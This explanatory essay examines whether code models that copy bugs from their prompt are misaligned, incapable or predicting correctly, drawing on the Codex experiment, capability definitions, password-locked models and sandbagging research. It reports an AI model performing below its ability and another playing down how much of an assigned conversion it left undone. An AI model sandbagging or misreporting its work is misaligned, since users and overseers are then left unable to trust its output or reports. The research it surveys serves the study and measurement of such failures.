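# When a code model copies the bugs in its prompt: misalignment, capability limit or correct prediction?

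## How a code model comes to continue buggy code with more buggy code

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Programmers use one to finish the line they are typing or to write a function from a short description. When it runs as a coding agent, with access to files and tools, it can carry out a whole change to a project. These models have improved fast. Success rates on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that OpenAI released in 2021, have risen from single digits to above 95 percent, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

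After code that contains bugs, security holes or other defects, a code model tends to write worse code than it does after clean code, even though the user hasn't asked it to repeat the defects. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) measured this tendency in OpenAI's Codex model and called it misalignment. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) found it for security flaws in every agent tested, including agents running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A neutral name for it is context matching, since the quality of the new code resembles that of the old. The name is useful because it leaves the cause open, and people disagree about the cause and about whether anything has gone wrong.

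### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Everything the model receives before it starts to write is its context. In the simplest case, the context is the file up to the cursor. Many code models also take in the text after the cursor, because their developers trained them to fill in missing text using what comes before and after it. A coding agent also adds the files it opens and the output of the commands it runs, so a bug can enter the context without the user pasting it or knowing it exists.

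The model uses the context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It learns to do this through next-token prediction on existing text. At each position in the text, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average penalty.

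Codex's training data was 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories. Chen and colleagues removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, but none of these filters checked whether the code worked. If a programmer wrote a broken loop, the broken loop is the correct prediction in training, and the model is penalized for predicting a repaired version.

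The software around the model produces new code by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the context and has the model compute the next set. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The process does not stop by itself at the end of the requested function, so Chen and colleagues had to cut Codex off whenever it began a new function or class. Because the draw is random, the same request can yield a correct program on one run and a faulty one on the next. Each token also becomes part of the context for all the later ones, so an early mistake can shape the rest of the function.

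### Base models and post-trained models

A model that has had only this predictive training is a base model. It continues documents and has no separate channel for requests, so a user who wants a function types its name and a docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top of a function, and the model continues from there. Codex worked this way. Chen and colleagues describe it as fine-tuned, but the fine-tuning was more next-token prediction, on code instead of general text, so it counts as a base model here.

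Most people use post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant or agent. One method is supervised fine-tuning on pairs of requests and good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's own outputs with human ratings or automatic checks and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Post-training changes a model's probabilities, but the model still writes by continuing text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, explain that the software formats the conversation as a dialogue and the model samples a continuation of the assistant's part. Even a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if the context makes helpful answers likely. Marks and colleagues describe an early method that used context matching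 in this way, by placing fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful assistant, before the user's question. Post-trained models still compute every token from the whole context, including any buggy files, so one might expect them to keep some of the tendency to continue buggy code with more buggy code, though experiments are needed to show how much.

### An invented example

In Python, `range(1, n)` produces the numbers from 1 to n − 1, so a loop that should include n needs `range(1, n + 1)`. A programmer who forgets this makes an off-by-one error, and the loop runs one time too few. Suppose a file contains three functions, each with an off-by-one error.

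```python
def sum_to(n):
    """Return the sum of the numbers from 1 to n."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i
    return total

def count_multiples(n, d):
    """Return how many numbers from 1 to n are divisible by d."""
    count = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        if i % d == 0:
            count += 1
    return count

def last_items(items, k):
    """Return the last k items of a list."""
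    return items[len(items) - k + 1:]
```

The user has not noticed any of this and asks for a fourth function, `sum_squares`, which should return the sum of the squares of the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes:

```python
def sum_squares(n):
    """Return the sum of the squares of the numbers from 1 to n."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
        total += i * i
    return total
```

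For n = 3, this function should return 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, but it returns 5. When the user gives the same model the same description in an empty file, it writes `range(1, n + 1)` and the function returns 14.

The two versions differ at one point, after `range(1, n`, where the next token can close the bracket or begin `+ 1`. Although only the preceding text differs, the model gives most of the probability to `+ 1` in the empty file and to the closing bracket in the flawed one.

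### How researchers score the result

A person can spot the error in `sum_squares`, but experiments involve thousands of programs, so researchers use unit tests, small checks that call a function with a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. An attempt counts as correct if it passes every test for the task. Chen and colleagues argued for this over the older practice of measuring how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, since programs that look quite different can do the same job. They also found that incorrect programs often scored higher on resemblance than correct ones. The faulty `sum_squares`, for example, differs from the correct version by a few characters.

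HumanEval has 164 handwritten problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. One asks for a function that recognises prime numbers. Several of the Codex attempts that Chen and colleagues print try every possible divisor from 2 upwards and return "prime" if none divides the number. This works for every whole number above 1, but it also returns "prime" for 1, so those attempts fail.

The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass. Because sampling is random, a single failure is weak evidence about a model, so researchers run many tasks, often with several attempts at each. They usually report pass@k, which *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. To estimate it, they usually sample n attempts, count the number c that pass, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out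 of n. The fraction is the share of those picks that contain no correct attempt. If the model tries `sum_squares` five times in the flawed file and succeeds twice, pass@1 is 2/5, or 40 percent. Three of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no success, so pass@2 is 70 percent.

A model's score can depend heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. The largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and more than 70 percent with a hundred, so a model that usually fails at a task may still produce a correct solution now and then. The single-attempt score rose to 37.7 percent when Chen and colleagues further trained the same model on standalone functions they had checked for correctness.

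To measure context matching, an experimenter gives a model the same tasks after clean code and after flawed code and compares the pass rates. Code can pass the tests and still be wrong. Both versions of `sum_squares` return 0 for n = 0, for example, so both would pass a test suite that tried only that input. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for the security of generated code, defines "correct" as passing the provided tests and has a separate category for programs that pass them all but can still be successfully attacked. A drop in the pass rate also doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. It may have repeated the off-by-one error from the file or made an unrelated mistake. To tell which, someone has to look at the faulty programs or write tests that catch one particular flaw.

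### Three readings of the same event

Everyone in the dispute can accept the facts of the invented case. They disagree about what to call it.

On the misalignment reading, the model could have done what the user wants but didn't. It wrote `sum_squares` correctly in the empty file, and nothing in the request suggests that the user wants a broken function in this file. Beth Barnes (2021), who co-authored the Codex paper, describes the general worry in *Call for research on evaluating alignment* as a model that "knows" how to do something more useful but whose predictive training gives it no incentive to do so.

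On the capability-limit reading, the model could not write correct code in that file. Its success in an empty file doesn't show otherwise, because a misleading context may throw it off so badly that it can't. The failure would then be ordinary incompetence. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility as a challenge to their own conclusion.

According to the correct-prediction reading, nothing has gone wrong. Whoever wrote the first three functions got the end of the range wrong each time and would probably do the same in a fourth, and the model was trained to make that kind of inference. When the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI safety research, praised the Codex experiment in 2021 as a demonstration of misalignment, one reader replied that the result was "intended behavior" for a model of this type.

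Which of these readings is right affects what a developer should do next. If flawed context overwhelms the model's abilities, the remedy is a more capable model, and the problem should shrink as models get better at working in messy files. If the model is misaligned, it already has the ability to write better code, so a more capable model need not do better, and the remedy is different training. Chen and colleagues suggest removing buggy code from the training data, labelling the data by quality and then asking for high-quality code, fine-tuning on code known to be good, or reinforcement learning from human ratings. They expected the gap between what a model can write and what it does write to grow with scale, as it had across the sizes of Codex they tested.

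Someone who accepts the correct-prediction reading would start by changing the prompt. The user could fix the three functions before asking for the fourth, or say that the new one must be correct regardless of the rest of the file. On this reading too, there is no reason to expect the problem to fade on its own, at least in base models. Rohin Shah, who writes the newsletter, suggested that the gap grew with model size because larger models are better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones. If so, a stronger predictor would reproduce the user's off-by-one errors more reliably than a weaker one.

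## The argument that copying bugs is misalignment

Codex's training rewarded it for writing code that resembled existing code, whether or not that code would help a user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the copying of bugs an alignment failure. Under their informal definition, a system is misaligned if people want it to do some task X and it is "capable" of X but "chooses" not to do it. A system that can't do X is incompetent rather than misaligned.

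They wanted the distinction because they were looking for problems that would persist or get worse as models became more capable, and ordinary incompetence should decrease. They thought this kind of misaligned behaviour was unlikely to cause significant harm in the models of 2021. But they worried that a much more capable model, trained on users' approval, might write obfuscated code that looks good even to a careful reader and does something harmful. Rohin Shah liked the experiment for a similar reason, writing in the Alignment Newsletter that dangerous AI systems would "know" how to do what people want but not be "motivated" to do it.

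Chen and colleagues put words like "chooses" and "motivated" in quotation marks because it is unclear how far these words apply to a language model. In an appendix, they try to make the same point without them.

### Intent alignment

The appendix starts from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 idea that an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls building such a system the intent alignment problem. The paper presents this as half of the larger problem of getting an agent to behave as people want. The other half is making the agent competent enough to carry out its intention.

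A programmer who tries to deliver what a client asked for but misreads a date format is aligned in this sense. Learning more about dates would make them a better programmer but no more aligned. Kenton and colleagues argue that solving the intention half of the problem might be enough to avoid the most damaging behaviour, because an agent with the right intention goes wrong by mistake rather than out of malice.

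It is hard to say what it means for a program to intend something. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to express this mathematically, and they find it unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. We could ask a system what it is trying to do, but we wouldn't know whether to trust the answer.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is ambiguous how the definition applies to Transformers, the type of neural network used in Codex. But they suggest that, given its training, Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt in the manner of its training data than as "trying" to be helpful.

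One can accept this comparison without believing that Codex has a mind. In their work on the incentives of AI agents, Kenton and colleagues mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance treats a system as an agent with an objective as long as doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not the objective corresponds to anything physical inside it. Chen and colleagues' comparison can be read in the same way, since they immediately derive predictions from it. If Codex is "trying" to continue the prompt, it should follow confused code with confused code, insecure code with insecure code and biased code with biased code, even where it could do better. It should also sometimes introduce such flaws after fairly good prompts.

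Chen and colleagues have some evidence on the last prediction. They gave Codex models of different sizes five standard prompts asking for code that sets up encryption, and counted clearly insecure choices, such as RSA keys shorter than 2048 bits. The models made such choices frequently, with no robust trend over a tenfold range of model sizes. They took this to suggest an alignment problem, but on its own it is weak evidence. If none of the models had learned which settings are secure, the trend would also be flat, and the cause would be a lack of knowledge. Calling the behaviour misaligned requires some reason to think that the models could have done better.

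### The capability-gap definition

The formal definition includes that requirement. It replaces intent with facts about what a model does and can do, and it has two parts.

1. A model is capable of a task X if it has the capacity to perform X, even if that capacity is latent. Either of two findings is enough to establish this:
   - Someone can get the model to perform X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pre-training used, by "model surgery", or by some other technique that draws on latent abilities instead of adding new ones.
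   - There is another task Y that the model cannot solve without doing X, and the model is capable of Y.
2. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is both:
   - (a) capable of outputting A, and
   - (b) capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

The definition can be called the capability-gap definition because it depends on the gap between what a model does and what it could do. Requirement (a) is its capability condition, and requirement (b) is its discrimination condition.

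In the invented case of `sum_squares`, A is the version with `range(1, n + 1)` and B is the faulty version that the model wrote. The capability condition is that the model could have written A, and its success in an empty file is evidence that it could. The discrimination condition is needed because some users want B. A teacher preparing a debugging exercise might have three functions with off-by-one errors and want a fourth to match. If a model can't distinguish the teacher's file from that of a programmer who has made a mistake, it can't determine which function to write. The definition doesn't count this failure to understand the user as misalignment.

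These conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. The tests of capability in the first part are also sufficient but not necessary. If every prompt and every round of fine-tuning fails to produce correct code, the model may lack the ability, or researchers may not have found how to bring it out. Chen and colleagues accept that it is difficult to determine whether a model is fully aligned. They say the field especially needs tools for understanding a model's workings, for cases where its inputs and outputs don't settle the question.

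Because the definition leaves out intent, it can count an honest mistake as misalignment. Suppose a tired programmer who knows how `range` works leaves out the `+ 1` by accident. The programmer could have written the right version and could tell that the client wanted it, so both conditions hold. Yet the programmer was trying to help, and so is aligned in Christiano's sense. Chen and colleagues write that no satisfactory formalization of alignment exists yet, and they concede in a footnote that their definition has "various problems and subtleties", which they don't explain.

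### The experiment

Chen and colleagues used 158 problems from HumanEval, each with a correct reference solution. They took the first 30 in alphabetical order of function name and wrote a subtly buggy solution for each.

For every task, they built prompts under three conditions. In the first, three solved problems with correct solutions came before the task's docstring. In the second, the three solutions all contained subtle bugs. In the third, there were no solved problems. They drew the examples at random from the 30, always excluding the task that Codex was about to attempt. Some prompts also had a comment just before the task telling Codex to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

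They compared several sizes of Codex, whose models ranged from 12 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They sampled at a low temperature, 0.2, and scored the results with the HumanEval tests.

The appendix includes one of the buggy prompts, which shows what "subtle" meant. The function `bf` should return the planets whose orbits lie between those of two given planets. It works only if the first planet is nearer the Sun, so `bf("Earth", "Mercury")` returns an empty result instead of Venus. The docstring above the code lists that call with the right answer. A second function should sort the letters within each word, but one wrong variable name makes it sort the whole string. It still gives the right answer for a single word. Codex therefore read correct descriptions followed by code that did not quite match them, and then a correct description of its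 own task.

Chen and colleagues report the results as a graph, with these findings:

- Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones.
- The gap was larger for larger models.
- The instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap.
- With no examples, Codex also wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

The last finding affects how to read the first. Correct examples may raise a model above its usual level, for instance by indicating that a careful programmer wrote the file. If so, harm from the buggy examples explains only part of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, and help from the correct ones explains the rest. This makes no difference under the capability-gap definition, which compares a model's output with the best it can do. Codex fell short of its best even when nothing in its context was wrong.

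The gap may widen with model size partly because small models solved few problems to begin with. On HumanEval without examples, the 12-million-parameter model solved 2.0 percent of problems in one attempt and the 12-billion-parameter model solved 28.8 percent. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of its correct answers, the smallest model would drop by half a percentage point and the largest by about seven, so the gap would widen even though the bugs affected both models in the same proportion. The widening gap is therefore only modest support for Shah's suggestion that larger models are better at picking up the link between earlier and later bugs. It does support the more limited claim that larger models left more of their ability unused, which is all that Chen and colleagues need for their concern about scale.

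### The argument, premise by premise

Chen and colleagues go from these results to their conclusion in one short paragraph. Spelled out, the argument has five premises.

1. After buggy examples, Codex writes code with more bugs than it does after correct examples, even when the prompt tells it to write correct code. (Measured.)
2. The user would prefer the code with fewer bugs. (Assumed, though the task makes it hard to doubt.)
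3. Codex is capable of writing code with fewer bugs than it writes after buggy examples. (Inferred from how it does after correct examples.)
4. Codex is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants correct code from situations where the user wants buggy code. (Assumed.)
5. A model is misaligned if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, and is capable both of giving the preferred output and of telling when the user wants it. (Adopted as a definition.)

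Therefore Codex is misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Someone who holds the capability-limit reading will reject premise 3, and someone who holds the correct-prediction reading will most naturally reject premise 5. The newsletter reader who called the result "intended behavior" was in effect refusing to use the word "misaligned" as premise 5 does.

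The evidence for premise 1 is a controlled comparison in which only the examples change and the tasks, tests and models stay the same. Premise 2 is also well supported, at least when the prompt includes the instruction, because the user has then explicitly asked for correct code. Without the instruction, we have to infer what the user wants from the docstrings. They describe working functions, so the user presumably wants working code.

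Premise 3 relies on the inference that Codex must be able to write better code because it did so for the same tasks when the examples were correct. Swapping the examples is a form of prompt engineering, which counts as proof of capability under the definition. It also seems a fair way to draw out an existing ability, because three solutions to other problems don't teach a model how to solve this one. But the comparison only shows what Codex can do without the bugs in its context. Someone could accept that result and still deny that Codex can write good code when the bugs are present.

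Premise 4 has the least support. Chen and colleagues instructed the model to write correct code, and they assume that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction, but they did not report doing the fine-tuning. Under the first part of the definition, if a small amount of fine-tuning would get Codex to detect the instruction, then Codex already has the ability to detect it, and so it can tell a user who wants correct code from one who doesn't.

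The assumption is easy to believe, since a simple text search could find a fixed comment. It is harder to infer that a model that can detect a comment can also tell what a user wants, and critics of the definition have questioned whether the discrimination condition works as stated. The experiment offers one small piece of direct evidence, which is that adding the instruction slightly improved Codex's code.

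When the prompt doesn't include the instruction, the fine-tuning assumption doesn't help, because Codex has no instruction to detect. It would have to infer from the docstrings, or from its general knowledge of programmers, that the user wanted working code. Such prompts are more common in practice, and they include the one from the user who asked for `sum_squares` without noticing the errors in the file. As stated, the 2021 argument covers only users who explicitly ask for correct code. Extending it to everyone else requires assuming that Codex can infer what they want, which may well be true but which Chen and colleagues did not test.

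### Was Codex thrown off by unusual input?

Chen and colleagues raise an objection to premise 3 themselves and call it probably the most important subtlety in their results. Models often do badly on out-of-distribution input, meaning input unlike anything in their training data. If the buggy prompts were strange enough, Codex may have been incapable of writing good code after them. The result would then be a robustness failure, meaning a breakdown under unfamiliar conditions, and not misalignment.

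They consider this unlikely to be a large factor, because the GitHub data contains plenty of poor-quality code and they designed the bugs to be a kind that should be common there. The buggy code compiles and often runs without errors but gives a wrong answer, for example because of an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character.

This reply is reasonable, but it relies on what the training data probably looks like, not on a measurement of how Codex handled the prompts. Off-by-one errors are common, but files with several puzzle-like functions in a row, each with a careful docstring and worked examples that its own code gets wrong, must be rarer. The prompts with correct examples had the same layout, though, so layout alone can't explain the difference. That leaves the mismatch between descriptions and code as the only basis for the objection.

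At least one of the bugs is also cruder than the description suggests. The third example in the printed prompt should list prime numbers, and its last line is `return x if is_prime(x)`. Python requires an `else` in an expression like this, so the function can't run. Programmers tend to notice such an error immediately, so it should be much less common in published code than an off-by-one error. One such example among thirty is unlikely to explain the whole result, but a repeat of the experiment should check that every buggy solution at least runs.

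Chen and colleagues' reply to the charge that Codex was confused also supports the view that it was predicting correctly. The more buggy code there was in the training data, the more chances Codex had to learn that bugs tend to come in groups, and the more natural it is to say that it continued the buggy prompts as it was trained to. Chen and colleagues would agree with that description, since their complaint is that Codex was trained to do something other than help the user.

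### The definition after Codex

The models in the experiment are now obsolete, but researchers still use its design. Sun and colleagues, for instance, gave current coding agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the related code already in the repository. Later writers still use the definition too, although they have tended to simplify it.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines misalignment for research on how people can supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task if a small-to-moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning or a few examples in the prompt, makes it perform well. A capable model is misaligned if it performs poorly when someone just asks it to do the task, with no examples. For instance, a language model may have memorised more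 medical research than any one clinician, along with a good deal of outdated or false material, so its medical advice may not reflect the best of the material it memorised.

This version keeps the capability condition but drops the discrimination condition, so a model that misjudges what the user wants can count as misaligned if a modest intervention would correct it. Because Bowman and colleagues define poor performance using prompts without examples, their version applies most directly to the finding that Codex fell short of its abilities even when its context contained no bugs.

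Jan Leike, who co-wrote the Codex paper, gives a shorter version of the argument in the essay *What is the alignment problem?*. A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Any failure at the task is then a capability problem, an alignment problem or both. To show that a system is misaligned, one has to prove that it could have done the task, and Leike cites the Codex analysis as an example. Leike also warns that proving this is very hard in general. A customer service representative who fails to answer a question may not know the answer, or may know it but have orders not to give it, and the caller can't easily tell which.

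The same difficulty comes up with much stronger models. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Redwood Research's 2026 account of working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes a request to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous tasks. Opus 4.5 wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and its report played down how much was missing. When asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. This suggests that the model could tell what the user wanted and that it had not delivered it, so the case fits the capability-gap definition fairly well. Other cases in the account are harder to classify. When a hard task came with complicated constraints, the models very often relaxed the constraints, which Redwood Research attributed to a mixture of not understanding the task and not checking whether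 the easier version was acceptable.

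## What it means to say the model could have written correct code

The model in the invented case writes a correct `sum_squares` in an empty file. The capability condition asks whether it could have written one in the flawed file as well, and "could have" might mean any of these:

- The model solves this problem in some context.
- The model solves problems of this kind at a higher average rate after clean code.
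- The model can solve this problem in this flawed context.

Chen and colleagues have evidence for the second claim, but someone who holds the capability-limit reading denies the third.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model attempts 100 problems once each after clean code and solves 30, then attempts them once each after buggy code and solves 20. At least ten problems must have gone right after clean code and wrong after buggy code. There could be as many as 30, if all 20 successes after buggy code were on other problems. The scores also don't show whether the model could have solved any of these with the buggy code present. Two very different models would get the same averages:

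| | After clean code | After buggy code |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | Solves 30 problems every time and the other 70 never | Solves 20 of those 30 every time and the other 80 never |
| Model B | Solves each of the 100 problems on 30% of attempts | Solves each of the 100 problems on 20% of attempts |

Buggy code in the prompt makes Model A unable to solve ten problems, as the capability-limit reading predicts. Its other 70 failures are unrelated to the bugs. Model B can solve every problem with or without buggy code in the prompt, so its failures happen by chance, though buggy code makes them more likely. Repeated attempts at each problem would distinguish the two models.

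*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) draws the same distinction with a hypothetical model that solves nine out of ten tasks on every attempt. Its pass rate can fall because it never solves three of the nine anymore, or because it still solves all nine but each only on some attempts. Each of 13 real models failed every attempt at some tasks in the "compound" version that it had solved in the baseline version.

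One can also define ability separately for each problem, by the probability that a single attempt succeeds. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a model as unable to solve a problem if this probability is below about 2.3 percent, because a model that fails 128 times in a row probably has a success rate below 3/128. It treats the model as able if the probability is at least 12.5 percent, which gives one expected success in eight attempts, and as in a transitional state if the probability falls in between. By this standard, Model B can solve all 100 problems even when its prompt contains buggy code.

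Whether the model counts as able to write the correct code can depend on how the experimenter samples. Suppose that in the flawed file, at temperature 1, the closing bracket has a probability of 60 percent and `+ 1` has 40 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.2, as in the Codex experiment, raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to one. The chance of `+ 1` falls to just under 12 percent, so the model drops below the threshold for ability even though the model itself is the same.

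Long programs raise a further difficulty because errors compound. If a program takes five steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it gets the whole program right about 17 percent of the time. At 30 percent per step, the figure is about 0.2 percent. Wang and colleagues use this arithmetic to explain how training can make an unsolvable problem solvable, but it also applies when accuracy falls. If flawed context made the model more likely to err at every step, a long program could become practically impossible to get right, even though the model could still get each step right some of the time.

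### Prompting and light fine-tuning

The capability-gap definition counts latent abilities, so it doesn't require the model to succeed in the situation where it failed. Prompting is the simplest way to reveal such an ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

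The correct examples in the Codex experiment pass this test. The comment telling Codex to write correct code is more relevant to the disputed claim, because it helped slightly when the buggy examples were still in the context.

Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the model can learn new things from it. The definition allows fine-tuning on "much" less data than pre-training used, which is a generous limit. A thousandth of Codex's 159 gigabytes of Python could hold more than 100,000 short functions, and a model could learn a great deal from them.

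To study the problem, Greenblatt and colleagues built models whose abilities they already knew. They trained each model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. For programming, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model without the password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

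On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem often recovered performance on other kinds too, even when they were locked with different passwords.

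Fine-tuning on poorer demonstrations, generated by the weaker model Llama 7B, worked less well. It raised the locked models above Llama's own level but not to the level they reached with the password. Reinforcement learning worked when the locked model sometimes produced a right answer to reward. On mathematics problems, the model that imitated Pythia did so too rarely for this to work. Researchers who didn't know how these models were made might have concluded that the ability was missing.

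A clean context works somewhat like a password, since the model writes good code with it and worse code without it. But Greenblatt and colleagues trained a simple rule into their models, and they warn that hidden abilities that arise naturally may depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also added most of their locks to models that were already trained. In a toy version of the experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Those models are the closer parallel to context matching, which presumably comes from pre-training.

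In an ordinary model, where nobody hid the ability, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an old ability or adds a new one. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The success rate on a chain closely followed the product of the success rates on its steps. They call the result a new capability, while other researchers say that such training only brings out what a model already has. Both sides can agree that the training strengthened existing skills, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as "new". The definition's contrast between harnessing latent capabilities and adding new ones also depends on what counts as new.

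### Model surgery

Chen and colleagues don't define "model surgery", but the phrase fits methods that directly alter a model's internal activity. Much of the recent work tests such methods on sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability in an evaluation.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set one component of a locked model's internal activity close to its value in an honest reference. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the gap between sandbagged and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also worked for locked code generation. The more common technique, adding a fixed amount to the model's activity, often failed because accuracy stayed low until the component crossed a threshold. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that an ability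 is absent. Locks created by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each required adjusting a different internal direction, so a method that undoes one of them may not undo context matching.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another. The method reveals hidden ability with little effect on the model's accuracy when it answers honestly. This is a useful check that the ability was already there, since an intervention that taught the model something would probably raise its honest accuracy too. The paper still describes fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations as the most widely used approach.

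Similar methods may also bring out abilities that nobody deliberately locked. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and translated the difference into a shift they could apply to a 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0 to 20.1 percent without further training. The gains were larger where the smaller model already had more of the ability from pre-training, which suggests that the shift mostly amplified an existing ability rather than transferring one from the larger model.

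These interventions fit one of two definitions of ability in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper. Under the first, a model has an ability over a stated set of inputs if it performs reliably on them. Under the second, it has the ability if some circuit inside it can do the computation, whether or not that circuit is active. A model that contains a working procedure for loop bounds is capable in every file under the second definition, but under the first it may be capable on clean files and not on flawed ones. Proponents of the misalignment and capability-limit readings can therefore agree about the mechanism but disagree about what "capable" means.

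### Inference from a harder task

The remaining route is to infer that a model can do a task X from its success at a task Y that requires X. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly can presumably add single digits.

A commenter on Beth Barnes's 2021 call for research objected that behaviour alone can never establish that a model is able to do some task X. When the model does another task Y, we can't see from the outside that it did X along the way. We can know at most that it did something whose result logically implies the result of X.

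Writing a correct function for the variance of the whole numbers from 1 to n doesn't show that a model can write `sum_squares`. The textbook method adds up the squares of the numbers, but the variance also equals (n² − 1)/12, and a model that has memorised this formula doesn't need to sum anything. A mathematician could work out the sum of squares from the variance, but the model might not be able to.

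Barnes agreed that the inference requires some assumptions about the model's internals, but she hoped that near misses would matter little in practice. If a model can do X only in combination with something else, a little more thought or learning might well let it do X alone. That is close enough if the worry is that a model could use its knowledge of X in a plan to outsmart people. One reason she gave for keeping the route is that prompting and fine-tuning might never reveal some of what a model knows. A model might be able to use X in its plans but not in its output, much as people have subconscious knowledge that they can't put into words.

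The commenter found this plausible but replied that it provides good evidence of capability rather than a demonstration of it. They also pointed out that doing arithmetic is different from outputting arithmetic. This matters for Codex because the capability condition requires that the model could have *output* the better code. Proof that a model computes the right loop bound internally wouldn't show that it can write that bound in a flawed file.

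### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists face a similar problem with people. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because of anxiety, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) apply the usual distinction between performance and competence to language models. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers are quick to doubt a model's competence when it performs well, but slow to consider that a competent model might perform badly.

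A model can do badly on a test because the test makes a demand irrelevant to the ability being measured. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested models' knowledge of English both by asking which of two sentences was better and by reading off the probability the model gave to each. The probabilities generally gave results as good or better, so a wrong answer to the question doesn't show that the model doesn't know the grammar.

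Measuring probabilities directly doesn't help Codex much. A base model writes code by sampling from its probabilities, so there is no separate question to misread. If the closing bracket is more probable than `+ 1` in the flawed file, the direct measurement also gives the wrong answer.

Mechanistic interference, Millière and Rathkopf's term for one process inside a network disrupting another, is a more promising comparison. Researchers found that small networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock) had already formed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling the results. Something similar may happen in the flawed file. If a tendency to copy nearby patterns overrides a working procedure for loop bounds, the model is competent but performs badly.

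But the flawed context may not be a mere distraction. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes. If it lies in other parts, it is an outside factor that masks the system's competence. A code model's sensitivity to nearby code probably explains some of its successes, since it helps the model use the right variable names and follow the project's conventions. If the same sensitivity leads the model to copy bugs, the failure comes from part of what makes it good at programming.

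### Able if it tried

Philosophers have long analysed being able to do something as meaning that you would succeed if you tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". These conditions include the choice of prompt, so a model that fails after buggy code can still write correct code if it reliably does so in some other setting.

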